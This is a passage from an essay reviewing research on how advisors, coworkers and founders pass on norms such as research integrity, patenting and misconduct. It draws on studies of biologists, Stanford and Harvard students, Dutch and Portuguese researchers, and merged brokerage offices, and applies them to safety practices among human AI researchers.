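Shared surroundings are also a problem for the weighted estimates. Some universities have a helpful patent office, some areas of biology produce more patentable discoveries, and scientists often keep working in a similar area after they leave. Patenting also seems to spread among colleagues, as Bercovitz and Feldman found in medical schools, so part of what looks like the advisor's influence may come from other colleagues.

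An advisor may change what a student does without changing the student's attitudes. For example, a postdoc may go on to patent because they left the lab with an easily patented project or a good patent lawyer's number, without having changed their mind about whether academics should patent. The difference matters for safety norms because a student who reports flaws only when an advisor knows whom to email may stop after moving somewhere without such contacts.

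Still, the oral histories, the weights and the instruments have different weaknesses. Faulty memories, for example, would not bias an instrument. It would therefore be something of a coincidence if all three misled in the same direction. Together they are considerably better evidence of influence than a resemblance between advisors and students, though they concern only patents and an elite group of biologists.

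### Assigning mentors at random

The cleanest way to rule out selection is to assign mentors at random. In *Social influence in career choice* (2017), Eesley and Wang did this with students in Eesley's entrepreneurship class at Stanford. The students worked in teams on a business idea, and a random draw decided whether their mentors were entrepreneurs. About 61% of the teams got mentors who had started companies, according to Stanford Engineering's *How the right mentor can foster young entrepreneurs*. Innovation Growth Lab notes in its summary of the trial that the other mentors were similar in age, education and work experience. Each team had two mentors, and the course organizers expected them to spend 5 to 10 hours with the students over ten weeks, far less contact than a doctoral student has with an advisor.

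Eesley and Wang followed the students for about two years after graduation. In that time, 37% of those with entrepreneur mentors started or joined a new company, compared with 28% of the others. The mentors affected whether students joined a young company but not whether they founded one.

The effect of an entrepreneur mentor depended heavily on the student's parents. Among students who had not planned to start a company and whose parents were not entrepreneurs, having an entrepreneur mentor raised the share who started or joined one from 6% to 16%. Among those who had not planned to start one but had an entrepreneur parent, the share was about 26% with either kind of mentor. As with the scientists who changed fields, the people with the least earlier exposure changed the most. However, only about a quarter of the class had not planned to start a company, and roughly 31% had an entrepreneur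 parent. If students' plans were unrelated to their parents' work, the first group was only about a sixth of the class, so the size of its increase is uncertain.

Random assignment shows that the mentors caused the difference, but it does not show how. The course organizers asked mentors to share their professional networks with students, and an entrepreneur's network presumably includes more startups that are hiring. Some students may have taken a startup job because a mentor introduced them to someone, not because they thought differently about startups. That would also explain why the mentors had no effect on whether students founded startups, since an introduction helps less with founding a company than with getting a job.

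The students also seem to have learned some judgment. Those with entrepreneur mentors joined companies that were 16.7 months old on average, compared with 7.7 months for the others. The companies they started or joined also lasted longer, an average of 49.8 months compared with 32.4. Someone who has taken a risk can apparently make students more willing to take it and more selective about how they take it.

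In an earlier study of assigned contacts, former entrepreneurs made their classmates *less* likely to become entrepreneurs. Research on people who had chosen their own workplaces and regions had suggested the opposite. Lerner and Malmendier (2012), in *With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends*, examined 5,897 Harvard Business School students from the classes of 1997 to 2004. The school puts its students into sections of 80 to 95 people who take all their first-year classes together, and it does not let them switch. A one standard-deviation increase in a section's share of former entrepreneurs cut the share of their classmates who went into entrepreneurship by about one percentage point, or more than a quarter. The whole drop was in ventures that failed. Lerner and Malmendier think the former entrepreneurs helped their classmates to spot bad ideas.

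They warn that their sample is too unusual to compare directly with the earlier research. But they point out that several effects found among people who chose their own peers have disappeared when peers were assigned instead, even when the original researchers had controlled for many other factors. In one case, economists studied whether coworkers influence each other's decisions to save for retirement. When they repeated the work as a randomized experiment, they found a much smaller effect, if any.

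The Harvard result complicates research on inherited norms, nearly all of which relies on finding similarities between students and their advisors. Advisors who have seen a model cause harm might persuade their students to drop a risky project. Those students would have no testing records or incident reports to compare with their advisors', so a researcher looking for similar conduct would conclude that the advisors had no effect.

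### When students choose an advisor for safety

Liu and colleagues could use patents to study an advisor's influence because hardly anyone seemed to consider patents when choosing a laboratory. Many people who want to work on AI safety, however, consider safety first when choosing an advisor. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours publishes a list of dozens of names, *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, an essay for people interested in AI safety, says that an advisor may be anything from very helpful to harmful, but that students get to choose theirs. If students of the professors on such a list are more careful than other AI researchers, that is weak evidence that the professors made them so.

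Students who join a general machine learning group are an imperfect test of an advisor's influence, because while some come for the research topic or the professor's reputation, others are already interested in safety. In AI Safety Support's *AI Safety Applying to Graduate Studies*, the transcript of a 2021 panel, four doctoral students explained how to choose a supervisor. Rachel Freedman had wanted a top US program because people there were doing research relevant to safety. The other three put more weight on finding a good advisor, whatever the topic. Lewis Hammond knew a number of people with a strong interest in safety who were doing ordinary AI doctorates to build their skills first. *How to choose a PhD with AI Safety in mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is by one such student, who was about to start a doctorate on simulating crowds and already hoped to work on safety later.

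Four panelists invited by an AI safety organization can't show how common this is. But a few such people could seriously complicate a study, because they are hard to identify afterwards. Another panelist, Stephen Casper, recommended that applicants be able to describe their interests just as well in terms of everyday problems, such as self-driving cars or biased models. If an applicant follows this advice, the application may show no interest in safety, and even the advisor may not know about it. Shalizi and Thomas warn about this kind of unrecorded trait.

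Researchers could avoid much of this problem by giving students a short questionnaire before they start, asking how worried they are about harm from AI, why they applied to the group and which other advisors they considered. Among students who had shown no particular interest in safety, the study could then compare those who happened to join a careful advisor with those in the same area of machine learning who didn't. The names of the other advisors would be especially useful. If students resemble the advisor they joined much more than another they liked equally but who had no room, the difference is hard to explain by the students' original preferences.

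Chance probably plays a bigger part in these pairings than applicants would like. Physics Today describes a student, Rachel Nguyen, who made a spreadsheet of professors at each university that had accepted her. The professor who became her advisor wasn't on it, because he was a new hire and the department's website did not yet list him. The department put him on her schedule when she visited. If AI departments work similarly, some students end up with a safety-minded advisor largely by chance, and those students are the ones worth following to measure an advisor's influence. But the article also describes students asking each other what particular professors are like, so applicants may know more about an advisor's habits than Nguyen's case suggests.

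Researchers could also study general machine learning groups whose professor becomes worried about safety after running the group for years, because the students already there did not choose the professor for that reason. They could compare those students' conduct before and after the change with that of students in similar groups whose professors did not change. They would need the other groups because news about AI, such as a widely reported accident, might make all students more careful at the same time. They would also have to track anyone who left the group after the change.

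Companies offer something similar when they hire people first and assign them to managers later. A new employee may have picked the company for its reputation on safety, but is less likely to have picked the manager, so comparing managers within one company would avoid much of the selection. A reorganization that gives a whole team a new manager would be better still. These comparisons would not work if managers choose from the new hires, or if people can easily transfer away from a manager they dislike. Short fellowships could in principle assign mentors at random, as Eesley and Wang did.

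Students who choose an advisor for safety can find out from published papers that a professor works on making language models more honest. They are much less likely to know whether the professor warns a company before publishing a flaw, reruns a colleague's tests or keeps a record of experiments that went wrong. Students are therefore less likely to choose an advisor for these habits, so a researcher could compare students of different safety advisors to see whether they pick up their own advisor's habits. The comparison would stop working for any habit that an advisor became well known for, because students would start to choose the advisor for it.

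## How supervisors affect research integrity

*Research integrity* includes whether a professor admits a study's weak points in print or quietly drops results that don't fit its argument. Social scientists have measured it far more thoroughly than any safety norm. Both integrity and safety require people to resist something that would help their careers and to be candid about flaws in their own work. The main difference is that safety sometimes requires telling people less, while integrity nearly always requires telling them more.

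Almost all the evidence comes from one-time surveys in which researchers report their own conduct. These surveys can show that well-supervised students behave better, but not that supervision is the cause.

### Pressure, norms and the risk of detection

*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports on the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, which 6,813 academics of all ranks and fields completed. The response rate was about 21% at the eight institutions where it could be calculated. Respondents rated how often they had engaged in each of 11 questionable research practices over the past three years, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). About half (51.3%) rated at least one practice 5 or higher. Leaving negative results unpublished and saying too little about a study's flaws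 were among the most common practices.

Few people will admit to inventing data, even anonymously, so for fabrication and falsification the survey used a method called *randomized response*. In a simple version, each person secretly rolls a die, answers yes on a 1 and no on a 6 whatever the truth, and answers honestly on any other roll. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is an admission, but the group's rate can still be estimated. If everyone were innocent, about 16.7% would say yes, so a total of 22.2% suggests that about 8.3% are guilty. The actual Dutch estimate was 8.3%, or one researcher in twelve. The added randomness makes the results for misconduct much less precise than those for questionable practices.

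Few figures on research misconduct cover people close to AI. *NSF Fellows' perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity* (Roy and Edwards, 2023) surveyed 244 holders of a prestigious US graduate fellowship, just over half of them in computer science and engineering. Only 3.7% admitted research misconduct, but 31% knew directly of other graduate students who had cheated.

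In the Dutch survey, doctoral candidates and junior researchers were slightly more likely than postdocs and assistant professors to engage frequently in at least one questionable practice, but only after adjusting for other factors. Their odds were 1.16 times as high, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 54%. The unadjusted shares were almost identical, at 52.5% and 52.3%. The ranks differed more on particular practices. For example, 21.2% of the junior group often said too little about their studies' flaws, compared with 13.7% of associate and full professors. This is probably the survey item closest to a safety norm, because a researcher who leaves out a study's limitations may also leave out the tests that a model failed.

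The survey also measured pressures and beliefs that might explain such conduct. *Prevalence of responsible research practices among academics in The Netherlands* (Gopalakrishna, Wicherts and colleagues, 2022) used it to study 11 good practices as well, such as sharing data and keeping a record of research decisions. The table shows what was associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each factor. The last column gives the change in a researcher's average score for good practices, on the same scale from 1 to 7. An asterisk marks a result that is compatible with no relationship.

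| Factor | Odds ratio, frequent questionable practice | Odds ratio, fabrication or falsification | Change in good-practice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication pressure | 1.22 | 1.09* | −0.05 |
| Own belief in scientific norms | 0.88 | 0.79 | +0.13 |
| Belief that colleagues follow the norms | 0.91 | 1.20* | 0.00* |
| Expected detection by reviewers | 0.99* | 0.62 | 0.00* |
| Responsible mentoring | 1.01* | 1.06* | +0.15 |
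| Survival mentoring | 1.00* | 0.97* | +0.02* |

None of these relationships is very strong. If half of researchers under average publication pressure often engage in a questionable practice, an odds ratio of 1.22 means about 55% of those one standard deviation above average do. For misconduct, an odds ratio of 0.79 would lower a rate of 8.3% to about 6.7%, and one of 0.62 would lower it to about 5.3%. The 0.79 is also only just distinguishable from no relationship. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who has falsified data may then lose faith in the norms or come to believe that reviewers never notice anything.

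If fear of reviewers deters misconduct, it may still not support safety norms. A reviewer can notice a suspicious number in a paper but would have trouble noticing that nobody ran a safety test.

Respondents' average endorsement of the norms of science was 6.1 out of 7, but they rated their colleagues' adherence to them at only 4.2. On Bicchieri's account, this gap could make the norms less likely to last, because people's willingness to follow a norm depends partly on expecting others to follow it. In *The Contrary Research Environment*, Melissa Anderson, a professor at the University of Minnesota, describes the same gap among American scientists, many of whom see a good deal of questionable conduct in their own departments. She concludes that this everyday environment affects behavior far more than integrity courses do.

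By the early 1990s, American doctoral students in chemistry, civil engineering, microbiology and sociology were already markedly ambivalent about the traditional norms, which suggests that students don't simply start out believing in them and become disillusioned later. US and international students also differed significantly in which norms they accepted. Some of that difference presumably came from their earlier education, so an advisor is often working with views a student already holds.

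### What mentors seem to pass on

The Dutch survey distinguished *responsible mentoring*, which is guidance on doing research properly, from *survival mentoring*, which is advice on competing and getting ahead. Neither was visibly related to the odds of frequent questionable practices or of misconduct. When Gopalakrishna and colleagues averaged the ratings for all 11 questionable practices, responsible mentoring was associated with a score 0.02 points lower and survival mentoring with one 0.04 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7. Research Professional News' *Well-mentored young researchers may be less likely to engage in misconduct* nevertheless reported that responsible mentoring lowers the likelihood of questionable practices or misconduct. That is hard to reconcile with odds ratios of 1.01 and 1.06.

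Still, the survey may understate mentors' influence. Each figure in the table is adjusted for all the other factors, including the researcher's own belief in scientific norms. Suppose a mentor convinces a student that hiding a study's flaws is wrong, and the student stops hiding them. A comparison of students with the same beliefs would miss this effect, because it came entirely from changing the student's belief. If mentors work mainly by persuasion, we would expect an odds ratio near 1 even if they matter a great deal.

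The same adjustment did not remove the link between responsible mentoring and good practices, for which mentoring had the largest coefficient of any factor in the survey. Perhaps mentors mostly teach procedures, such as how to preregister a study or prepare data for others to use, which a student is unlikely to work out just from believing in openness. Students need less instruction to pick up bad practices. If this is right, a safety-minded advisor may have more success teaching students to run a particular test than persuading them not to exaggerate the result.

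Junior researchers scored 0.31 points lower on good practices than postdocs and assistant professors, and Gopalakrishna and colleagues suggest that inadequate supervision may be part of the reason. But they scored "not applicable" as "never", and the junior group chose "not applicable" most often for nine of the 11 practices. Among people who considered a practice applicable, the juniors sometimes did better than their seniors: 62.2% of them usually kept a comprehensive record of their research decisions, compared with 50.4% of associate and full professors. They did much worse on allocating authorship fairly, but a doctoral student often has little say in whose name goes on a paper.

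An older American survey asked about more kinds of mentoring and found stronger relationships. *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research* (2007) examined eight categories of problematic behavior, using 2002 survey responses from 1,479 early-career and 1,768 midcareer scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health. Early-career scientists had lower odds of such behavior if they had received mentoring on ethics, on research or on personal matters, and higher odds if their mentors had advised them on finances or on professional survival. According to LabOnline's *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007), survival mentoring was associated with unethical methods, misbehavior involving funds and peer review, and fabrication, falsification and plagiarism.

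Survival mentoring, which teaches students how to get ahead, was associated with more misbehavior in the American survey but had almost no association with it in the Dutch one. The American result doesn't show that this advice leads students to cheat, because mentors in a highly competitive field have more reason to give it and their students have more reason to cut corners, whatever the mentors say. Anderson told LabOnline that a sense of competition itself went with more misbehavior. The American analysis adjusted for gender, field and type of degree, while the Dutch one also adjusted for competition and for pressure to publish and win funding. That may explain the different results, although the surveys also differ in country, period and questions.

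Among the midcareer scientists, mentoring on ethics was associated with better behavior in only one of the eight categories, compliance with policy. A mentor's influence may fade over a career, but the midcareer and early-career groups were different people, and the midcareer group had trained earlier, so the comparison can't show that anyone's conduct changed.

### Changing a student's mind or making the decision

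A supervisor can affect how a student does research in at least two ways. The student may come to share the supervisor's view of what is acceptable, or the supervisor may make the decision for the student, for instance by handing over an analysis script. The first effect is more likely to last after the student leaves the group.

Krishna and Peter (2018), in *Questionable research practices in student final theses*, tried to separate these two routes. They surveyed 207 psychology students at German universities who were writing a bachelor's or master's thesis or had recently finished one. The students said which of 11 questionable practices they had used. They also rated how sensible or problematic they thought each practice was, and then how they believed their supervisor saw it.

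For questionable practices in analyzing and reporting data, such as rounding down a *p* value or presenting an unexpected result as a prediction, supervisors' perceived tolerance was linked to students' behavior both indirectly and directly. Students who thought their supervisor tolerated a practice tended to be more tolerant themselves, and more tolerant students admitted to more practices. One more point of perceived supervisor tolerance on a five-point scale was indirectly linked to an increase of about 3 percentage points in the share of these practices a student had used, which averaged 10.5%. Even among students with the same attitudes, those who thought their supervisor was more tolerant admitted to more practices.

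Krishna and Peter found only the direct route for practices in designing a study, such as stopping data collection once the result looks good. This makes sense because supervisors usually have more control over a thesis's design than over its write-up. But the percentages imply only about seven admissions of these practices in the whole sample, so a few different answers could have changed the result.

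A larger problem is that students reported both their supervisor's attitude and their own conduct, in the same questionnaire, and nobody asked the supervisors. A student who dropped an awkward data point might well assume, or prefer to believe, that the supervisor wouldn't mind. When Krishna and Peter reversed their model, putting the student's attitude before the supervisor's perceived attitude, the indirect path was again statistically significant.

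Students could say that they were unable to judge their supervisor's view, and many did. Depending on the practice, only 115 to 163 of the 207 gave a rating. The students' own attitudes correlated only moderately with those they attributed to their supervisors (0.41 on average), so they weren't simply giving the same answer twice. This makes pure guesswork less likely, but the students who felt able to judge may be the ones who project their own views onto their supervisors.

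A student's perception of an advisor is reasonable to measure when studying norms, since a student who wrongly thinks an advisor is relaxed about testing may test less. But measuring the perception doesn't show whether the advisor caused it. A researcher would also need to question supervisors separately and compare their answers with what their students believe and do. If many supervisors turned out to be stricter than their students thought, some could improve matters just by saying so.

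### Practices that few people think serious

Researchers mostly avoid practices they consider serious. Entradas, Feng and Carneiro e Sousa (2026), in *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity*, asked 1,573 researchers at Portuguese universities whether they had engaged in 12 questionable practices and how serious they considered each one. About 91% admitted to at least one, and the average was just over four. The 91% is far above the Dutch 51.3%, but the Dutch figure counts only practices people engaged in frequently.

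Listing authors who hadn't contributed enough was one of the practices respondents most commonly admitted to, and they rated it among the least serious of the 12 practices. They rated using someone's idea without credit the most serious, and 94% said they had never done it. Perceived seriousness was by far the best predictor of how many practices a person admitted to. Adding it to the statistical model raised the share of variation explained from 3% to 15%. A researcher one standard deviation stricter than average admitted to about 0.85 fewer practices.

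People may be more willing to engage in a practice if they think it is harmless. They may also have started doing it because everyone else did, and decided afterwards that it was harmless. Entradas and colleagues add that some people may deny engaging in practices they consider serious, to keep a good opinion of themselves. The survey asked about conduct and seriousness together, so respondents may also have tried to make their answers consistent.

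Younger researchers admitted to slightly more questionable practices and took them less seriously, but seniority made no clear difference to the number admitted. In Portugal, a researcher's age can be a poor guide to rank, because many spend years or even decades in temporary junior posts. Allum, Reid and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 47,000 researchers for *Researchers on research integrity*. Entradas and colleagues point out that junior researchers in that survey admitted to more questionable practices than their seniors in Europe but to fewer in the United States. This difference between regions suggests that inexperience alone does not explain the European result.

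Newcomers also don't seem to arrive with low standards. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* (Pet, Tijdink and colleagues, 2026) asked 332 doctoral candidates at Leiden University to rate the 61 standards in the Dutch code of conduct for research. Most candidates considered a breach more serious than the code does for 34 standards, and less serious for only one. The candidates answered while preparing for a compulsory course, and 73% of those eligible took part, so the results depend less on who volunteered than those of most integrity surveys.

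Candidates most often saw people break the standard requiring every author to have made a real intellectual contribution. In the medical faculty, 48% said they had seen this often, compared with 22% in the science faculty. Yet only 11% of the medical candidates classed it as misconduct, compared with 24% of the science candidates. We would expect these figures if trainees become more tolerant of whatever they see most often, though the groups are small and may have had different views from the start. If trainees do become more tolerant, it must happen quickly, because 62% of the medical candidates were still in their first year.

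In AI, the equivalent might be testing a model many times and reporting only the best result, or leaving a failed safety test out of a paper for lack of space. If everyone in a laboratory did this, a new student would probably learn it as the normal way to write a paper. An advisor who never recommended the practice could still pass it on by not objecting to it in drafts.

### Trainees who leave

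Supervisors can also change a group's norms without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 doctoral students, half of them careful, join a department where people often cut corners. Twenty of the careful students leave because they dislike what they see, while only ten of the others leave. Of the 70 who remain, 30 are careful, so the careful share has fallen from 50% to 43%. In a stricter department, ten careful students and twenty of the others might leave instead, which would raise the careful share to 57%. Both departments started with the same mix of students, and no student's behavior changed, but the next students to arrive would have quite different colleagues in each.

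*Leaving academia* (Kis, Mas Tur and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that about 60% of doctoral students in Europe, Australia and North America either drop out or take longer than planned. Most of them surely have reasons unrelated to ethics, such as money, health or a better job. Departures can change a group's norms only if the people who leave differ from those who stay in how they think research should be done.

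Kis and colleagues surveyed 391 doctoral candidates at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. Most were positive about their surroundings, but 22% said they had at some point gone without supervision, and 18% often thought seriously about leaving academia. These thoughts were more common among candidates who reported poor supervision (a correlation of 0.25) and among those who saw colleagues ignore basic quality assurance (0.24). The link with questionable practices elsewhere in the discipline was weaker, which suggests that people react mainly to what happens near them. Candidates who had learned to hide views that differed from their supervisor's also thought about leaving more often (0.27). If these candidates leave, their groups lose some of the people most likely to object.

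These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in supervision account for only about 6% of the differences in how often people think of leaving. The survey also measured only thoughts of leaving, and many people who have them never leave. Unhappy candidates may also judge their supervisors and their colleagues' honesty more harshly. Arlinghaus and Kekecs, whom Kis and colleagues cite, surveyed Dutch and Swedish doctoral candidates and asked more directly. They found that 24% had considered leaving academia because of questionable practices they had encountered. This is better evidence that such practices are a motive, though we still don't know how many candidates left or whether those who did were more careful than those who stayed.

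Departures from research also complicate comparisons between junior and senior researchers. The Dutch and Portuguese surveys reached only people still doing research, and Entradas and colleagues removed anyone known to have left academia. Professors are only those former students who stayed in research. When Dutch professors say they are more candid about their studies' flaws than doctoral candidates are, they may have learned to be, or the less candid members of their generation may have left. If careful people left at a higher rate, professors should look worse than students, unless experience had more than made up for the difference.

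Kis and colleagues recommend that universities use exit interviews to ask doctoral candidates whether poor research practices contributed to their decision to leave. In AI, it would be just as useful to ask where they are going. A careful student who leaves for a company's safety team is still in the field, but the professor's next students won't work alongside them.

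## How coworkers, employers and founders change what newcomers do

If a student learned to report every flaw but does so mainly because the people nearby do too, the habit may not last long in a job where nobody does. Such job changes are hard to study among AI researchers, but there is good evidence from medical professors, financial advisors and the staff of a technology company.

### When training and colleagues disagree

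US universities can own and license inventions that come out of federally funded research, but first a professor has to report the invention to the university by filing an *invention disclosure*. Bercovitz and Feldman (2008), in *Academic Entrepreneurs*, tracked 1,780 faculty members at two medical schools to see who took up this new duty. According to a University of Illinois news release about the study, some professors around the country resisted because they thought their work should be open to everyone. The duty therefore conflicted with science's older norm of openness, as withholding a dangerous method does in AI. Filing a disclosure also resembles reporting an incident, since both involve paperwork that an institution wants and a busy researcher can easily skip. Unlike an incident report, though, a disclosure may lead to income for the professor.

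Professors were more likely to file if they had trained at a university that was already active in licensing inventions. The longer ago they had finished training, the less likely they were to embrace the new norm. The effect of training may fade, but the older professors had also trained when fewer universities were active in licensing, so many of them may never have learned the norm.

Colleagues mattered too. When the head of a department filed disclosures, other members tended to take part as well, but sometimes only symbolically. Bercovitz said in the news release that some people conform to a directive only to please their superiors. Professors were more likely to adopt the practice in substance when they saw people they identified with filing.

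Form counts alone make the two kinds of adoption hard to tell apart, because a professor who files to please the boss fills in the same form as one who believes in the norm. Their behavior after the pressure ends is better evidence. A professor who stops filing when a new head takes over probably never accepted the norm. For AI, a researcher could check whether a team still runs its safety tests after the manager who demanded them has left.

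When professors' training conflicted with what their department did, they followed the department. Feldman said that people trained to be entrepreneurial "will revert if co-workers are not engaged", while people without that training could pick up the practice from their local group.

This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that postdoctoral advisors had a lasting effect on whether biologists patented. Both findings could be right if people follow their training unless their coworkers have a strong view. The biologists in Liu and colleagues' study were also an elite who ran their own laboratories, and such scientists can probably ignore their coworkers more easily than most.

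Some of the similarity within departments may come from hiring. SSTI's *Study Suggests Cultural Changes in Universities Could Be Key*, which summarizes a 2004 version of the research, says that departments may have hired people who already shared their attitude, or that such people may have chosen those departments. Bercovitz and Feldman suggested that both selection and social influence were at work. When they looked separately at professors who had only recently started filing, they found that the department head and peers were the main influences. Hiring does not easily explain why someone changes after years in the same job. The active departments also had no particular specialty in common, which counts against the idea that they filed more because their branches of medicine produce more inventions.

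If AI companies work the same way, graduates will probably move toward their team's level of care, whether it is higher or lower than their own. A company that hires ten safety-minded people might then get much less from them by putting each on a different team than by putting several on the same team. Bercovitz makes a similar point about building a critical mass. SSTI's summary is more optimistic about small numbers, since the 2004 version proposed that placing even a few active people might encourage others.

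### New coworkers through a merger

The evidence from medical schools can't fully separate influence from selection, because professors choose where to work. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) studies US financial advisors whose firms merged between 1999 and 2011, giving them new coworkers they had not chosen.

Dimmock and colleagues compared brokers at the same firm whose offices gained different coworkers in a merger. For example, two firms might both have offices in Atlanta and Boston, with a history of misconduct only among the second firm's Atlanta brokers. When the firms merge and combine their offices in each city, the first firm's Atlanta brokers join coworkers who have cheated clients, while its Boston brokers join coworkers with clean records. Both groups worked for the same company before and after the merger, so the reasons for the merger can't explain a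 difference between them. The method does assume that firms don't choose merger partners because of what goes on in particular offices.

*How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018) reports that brokers whose new coworkers had a history of misconduct were 37% more likely to commit misconduct themselves over the next three years. Because misconduct is rare, the absolute increase is small. If 15 of every 1,000 brokers would otherwise have offended, about 21 would. The study counted only customer complaints that ended in a settlement of at least $10,000 or a defeat in arbitration, so it misses brokers who cheated people without getting caught. It estimates that each case leads to another 0.59 cases among coworkers.

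A 2015 draft of the paper, which put the increase at 38%, describes the checks in detail. In one, Dimmock and colleagues randomly assigned the brokers from each merging firm to its combined offices 5,000 times by computer. If the result came from something about the firms in general, these randomly assigned coworkers should have predicted misconduct about as well as the real ones, but the real estimate was more than twice the largest of the 5,000 random estimates.

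Lax supervisors, who may have allowed misconduct both before and after the merger, do not seem to explain the result either. The estimate barely changed when Dimmock and colleagues accounted for supervisors with a record of misconduct, or when they left supervisors out of the sample. It also held when they compared offices of the same firm in the same county. About one in eight brokers at the acquired firms left, which could have distorted the result if honest people were quicker to quit. But the estimate fell only slightly when they treated the leavers as if they had joined the office where most of their old colleagues went.

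The draft also gives the simple misconduct rates after the merger, before any statistical adjustment, for brokers who had a clean record beforehand.

| Misconduct rate among old coworkers | New coworkers with a low rate | New coworkers with a high rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.51% | 2.42% |
| High | 1.99% | 2.41% |

Brokers from clean offices who met high-misconduct coworkers ended up offending about as often as brokers who had been around misconduct all along. Brokers from high-misconduct offices who met clean coworkers fell between these groups and brokers who had been around clean coworkers all along. We can't tell from the table whether the clean coworkers improved them. They may have offended at the rate they always would have, while brokers from high-misconduct offices who met more high-misconduct coworkers got worse.

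Even in the adjusted analysis, a high misconduct rate at a broker's original office was associated with about 45% higher odds of later misconduct, a slightly larger increase than for a high rate among the new colleagues. Brokers may have carried their old office's norms with them, but they had also chosen that office, and many of their old coworkers came along to the new one. The 45% figure therefore mixes influence with selection in a way that the merger result doesn't.

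Coworkers changed some brokers' conduct, but a broker's own record predicted misconduct far better than anyone else's. Of the brokers who had committed misconduct in the three years before the merger, 15.2% did so again in the three years after it, while 1.65% of the other brokers committed misconduct in that later period.

The effect also appeared stronger between people of similar age or the same ethnicity, and when the new coworkers came from the larger of the two offices, though these results are statistically weaker than the main one. If they are right, a new AI researcher may learn less from a senior scientist than from another recent graduate, and a small safety team that merges into a large product team is likely to change more than the product team does.

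### Whether good conduct spreads as readily

Dimmock and colleagues found no significant evidence that honest brokers made their coworkers more honest. In *Viral actions* (McQuater), Gerken says this surprised them. If people copy colleagues to fit in, they should copy good and bad behavior alike. Gerken's explanation is that people learn from what is unusual. Most brokers behave well, so watching another one do so teaches a newcomer nothing, while seeing someone cheat and prosper makes people reconsider what they could get away with.

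Other research supports this. *The Unequal Diffusion of Honesty and Dishonesty in Workplace Networks* used data from a large company and found that honest behavior did not spread between employees but dishonest behavior did, probably because employees told each other about opportunities for collusion. *Contagion of Pro- and Anti-Social Behavior Among Peers* (Dimant, 2018) reported an experiment in which anti-social behavior was generally more contagious than pro-social behavior.

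Coworkers' misconduct can occasionally make people behave better, at least for a day. WashU Olin's *Olin research* (2019) describes a study that used seven years of sales records to look for theft among more than 83,000 restaurant servers at 1,049 locations. Servers who stole tended to draw their coworkers into it, but when one server was stealing a lot, the others held back to avoid getting everyone caught, not because they had adopted a norm of honesty. An AI team that suddenly becomes careful after a colleague's public mistake may also just be trying to avoid getting caught, and checking whether it is still careful a year later would be the way to tell.

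Although these results look discouraging for anyone who hopes that a few careful people will improve a careless team, invention disclosures, which the universities wanted, did spread among the medical professors. One difference from the brokers' case is that disclosing was new. Professors who saw a colleague file could learn that it was possible, how to do it and that nobody thought less of the colleague for it, whereas a broker has nothing comparable to learn from a colleague who doesn't steal.

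Many AI safety practices are more like filing a disclosure than like refraining from theft. If hardly anyone on a team tests for a certain danger, anyone who does stands out, and by Gerken's reasoning colleagues should learn something from watching. Restraint is probably harder to pass on. When a researcher decides not to publish a dangerous method, colleagues may never find out that there was anything to publish. For them to learn from the decision, the researcher would have to tell them about it without giving away the details.

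### Newcomers who do not adapt

Coworkers also affect who stays. In *Enculturation Trajectories and Individual Attainment*, Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2016) studied 601 employees of a medium-sized American technology firm using 10.24 million internal emails sent over five years. They wanted to measure *enculturation*, the process by which a newcomer adjusts to a group's culture, without asking people about it. For each month, they compared the style of the emails each employee sent with the style of those they received.

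To keep technical vocabulary from dominating the comparison, they sorted words into categories such as pronouns, negations and emotional terms. This gave two lists of proportions, *O* for outgoing mail and *I* for incoming mail. They defined cultural fit as

fit = −log JS(*O*, *I*),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two lists of proportions are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. To calculate it, one averages the two lists to get a third, *M*, and then takes

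JS(*O*, *I*) = ½ Σ *O*<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*O*<sub>k</sub>/*M*<sub>k</sub>) + ½ Σ *I*<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*I*<sub>k</sub>/*M*<sub>k</sub>),

adding up over the categories *k*.

In a toy example with two categories, "we" and "us" make up 5% of the words in a newcomer's incoming mail and 10% of the words in the mail the newcomer sends. The divergence is about 0.0066, and the fit (using natural logarithms) is about 5.0. If the share in the newcomer's sent mail drops to 6%, the divergence falls to about 0.00035 and the fit rises to about 8.0.

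New employees typically fit in less well than the firm's average at first but reached that average by the end of their first year. An employee whose fit was near the bottom of the range had a 46% chance of being asked to leave within three years, about four times the chance for someone with a typical fit. How quickly people adapted mattered at least as much as how well they fit in at the start. Newcomers who started with a low fit and adapted fast did better than those who started with a high fit and failed to adapt.

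For roughly the first half of their time at the firm, people who quit by choice adapted just as well as colleagues who stayed. Then their language began to drift away from their colleagues'. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the drift as a sign of weakening attachment. An employer trying to understand why a careful researcher resigned would therefore learn more from that person's last year than from the first.

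The firm told Srivastava and colleagues that it weighed cultural fit heavily when hiring, yet its newcomers varied widely. This suggests that interviews are a fairly weak filter and that much of the sorting happens later, when the firm dismisses people who don't adjust. If so, a company can seem better at teaching its norms than it is, because it has dismissed some of the people who didn't learn them.

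Writing style isn't a safety norm, and the firm didn't dismiss anyone for style itself. Employees who are bad at the work or unhappy there may also write differently, and managers may then dismiss them for their work. But if colleagues also push out people who fail to adapt in more important ways, a new employee who keeps asking for more tests at a company in a hurry could be at risk. The same process could protect a careful team from someone who keeps skipping tests. To find out, a researcher would need to measure what employees write about testing and incidents, and check whether those who disagree with their team leave sooner.

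### Founders and the cultures they build

The first employees of a company have no established coworkers to learn from, so the founders have unusually strong influence. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) studied this in more than 100 young Silicon Valley technology companies. Their team asked founders whether they had had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" when they started the company, and sorted the answers by how the founders meant to keep employees, choose them and control their work.

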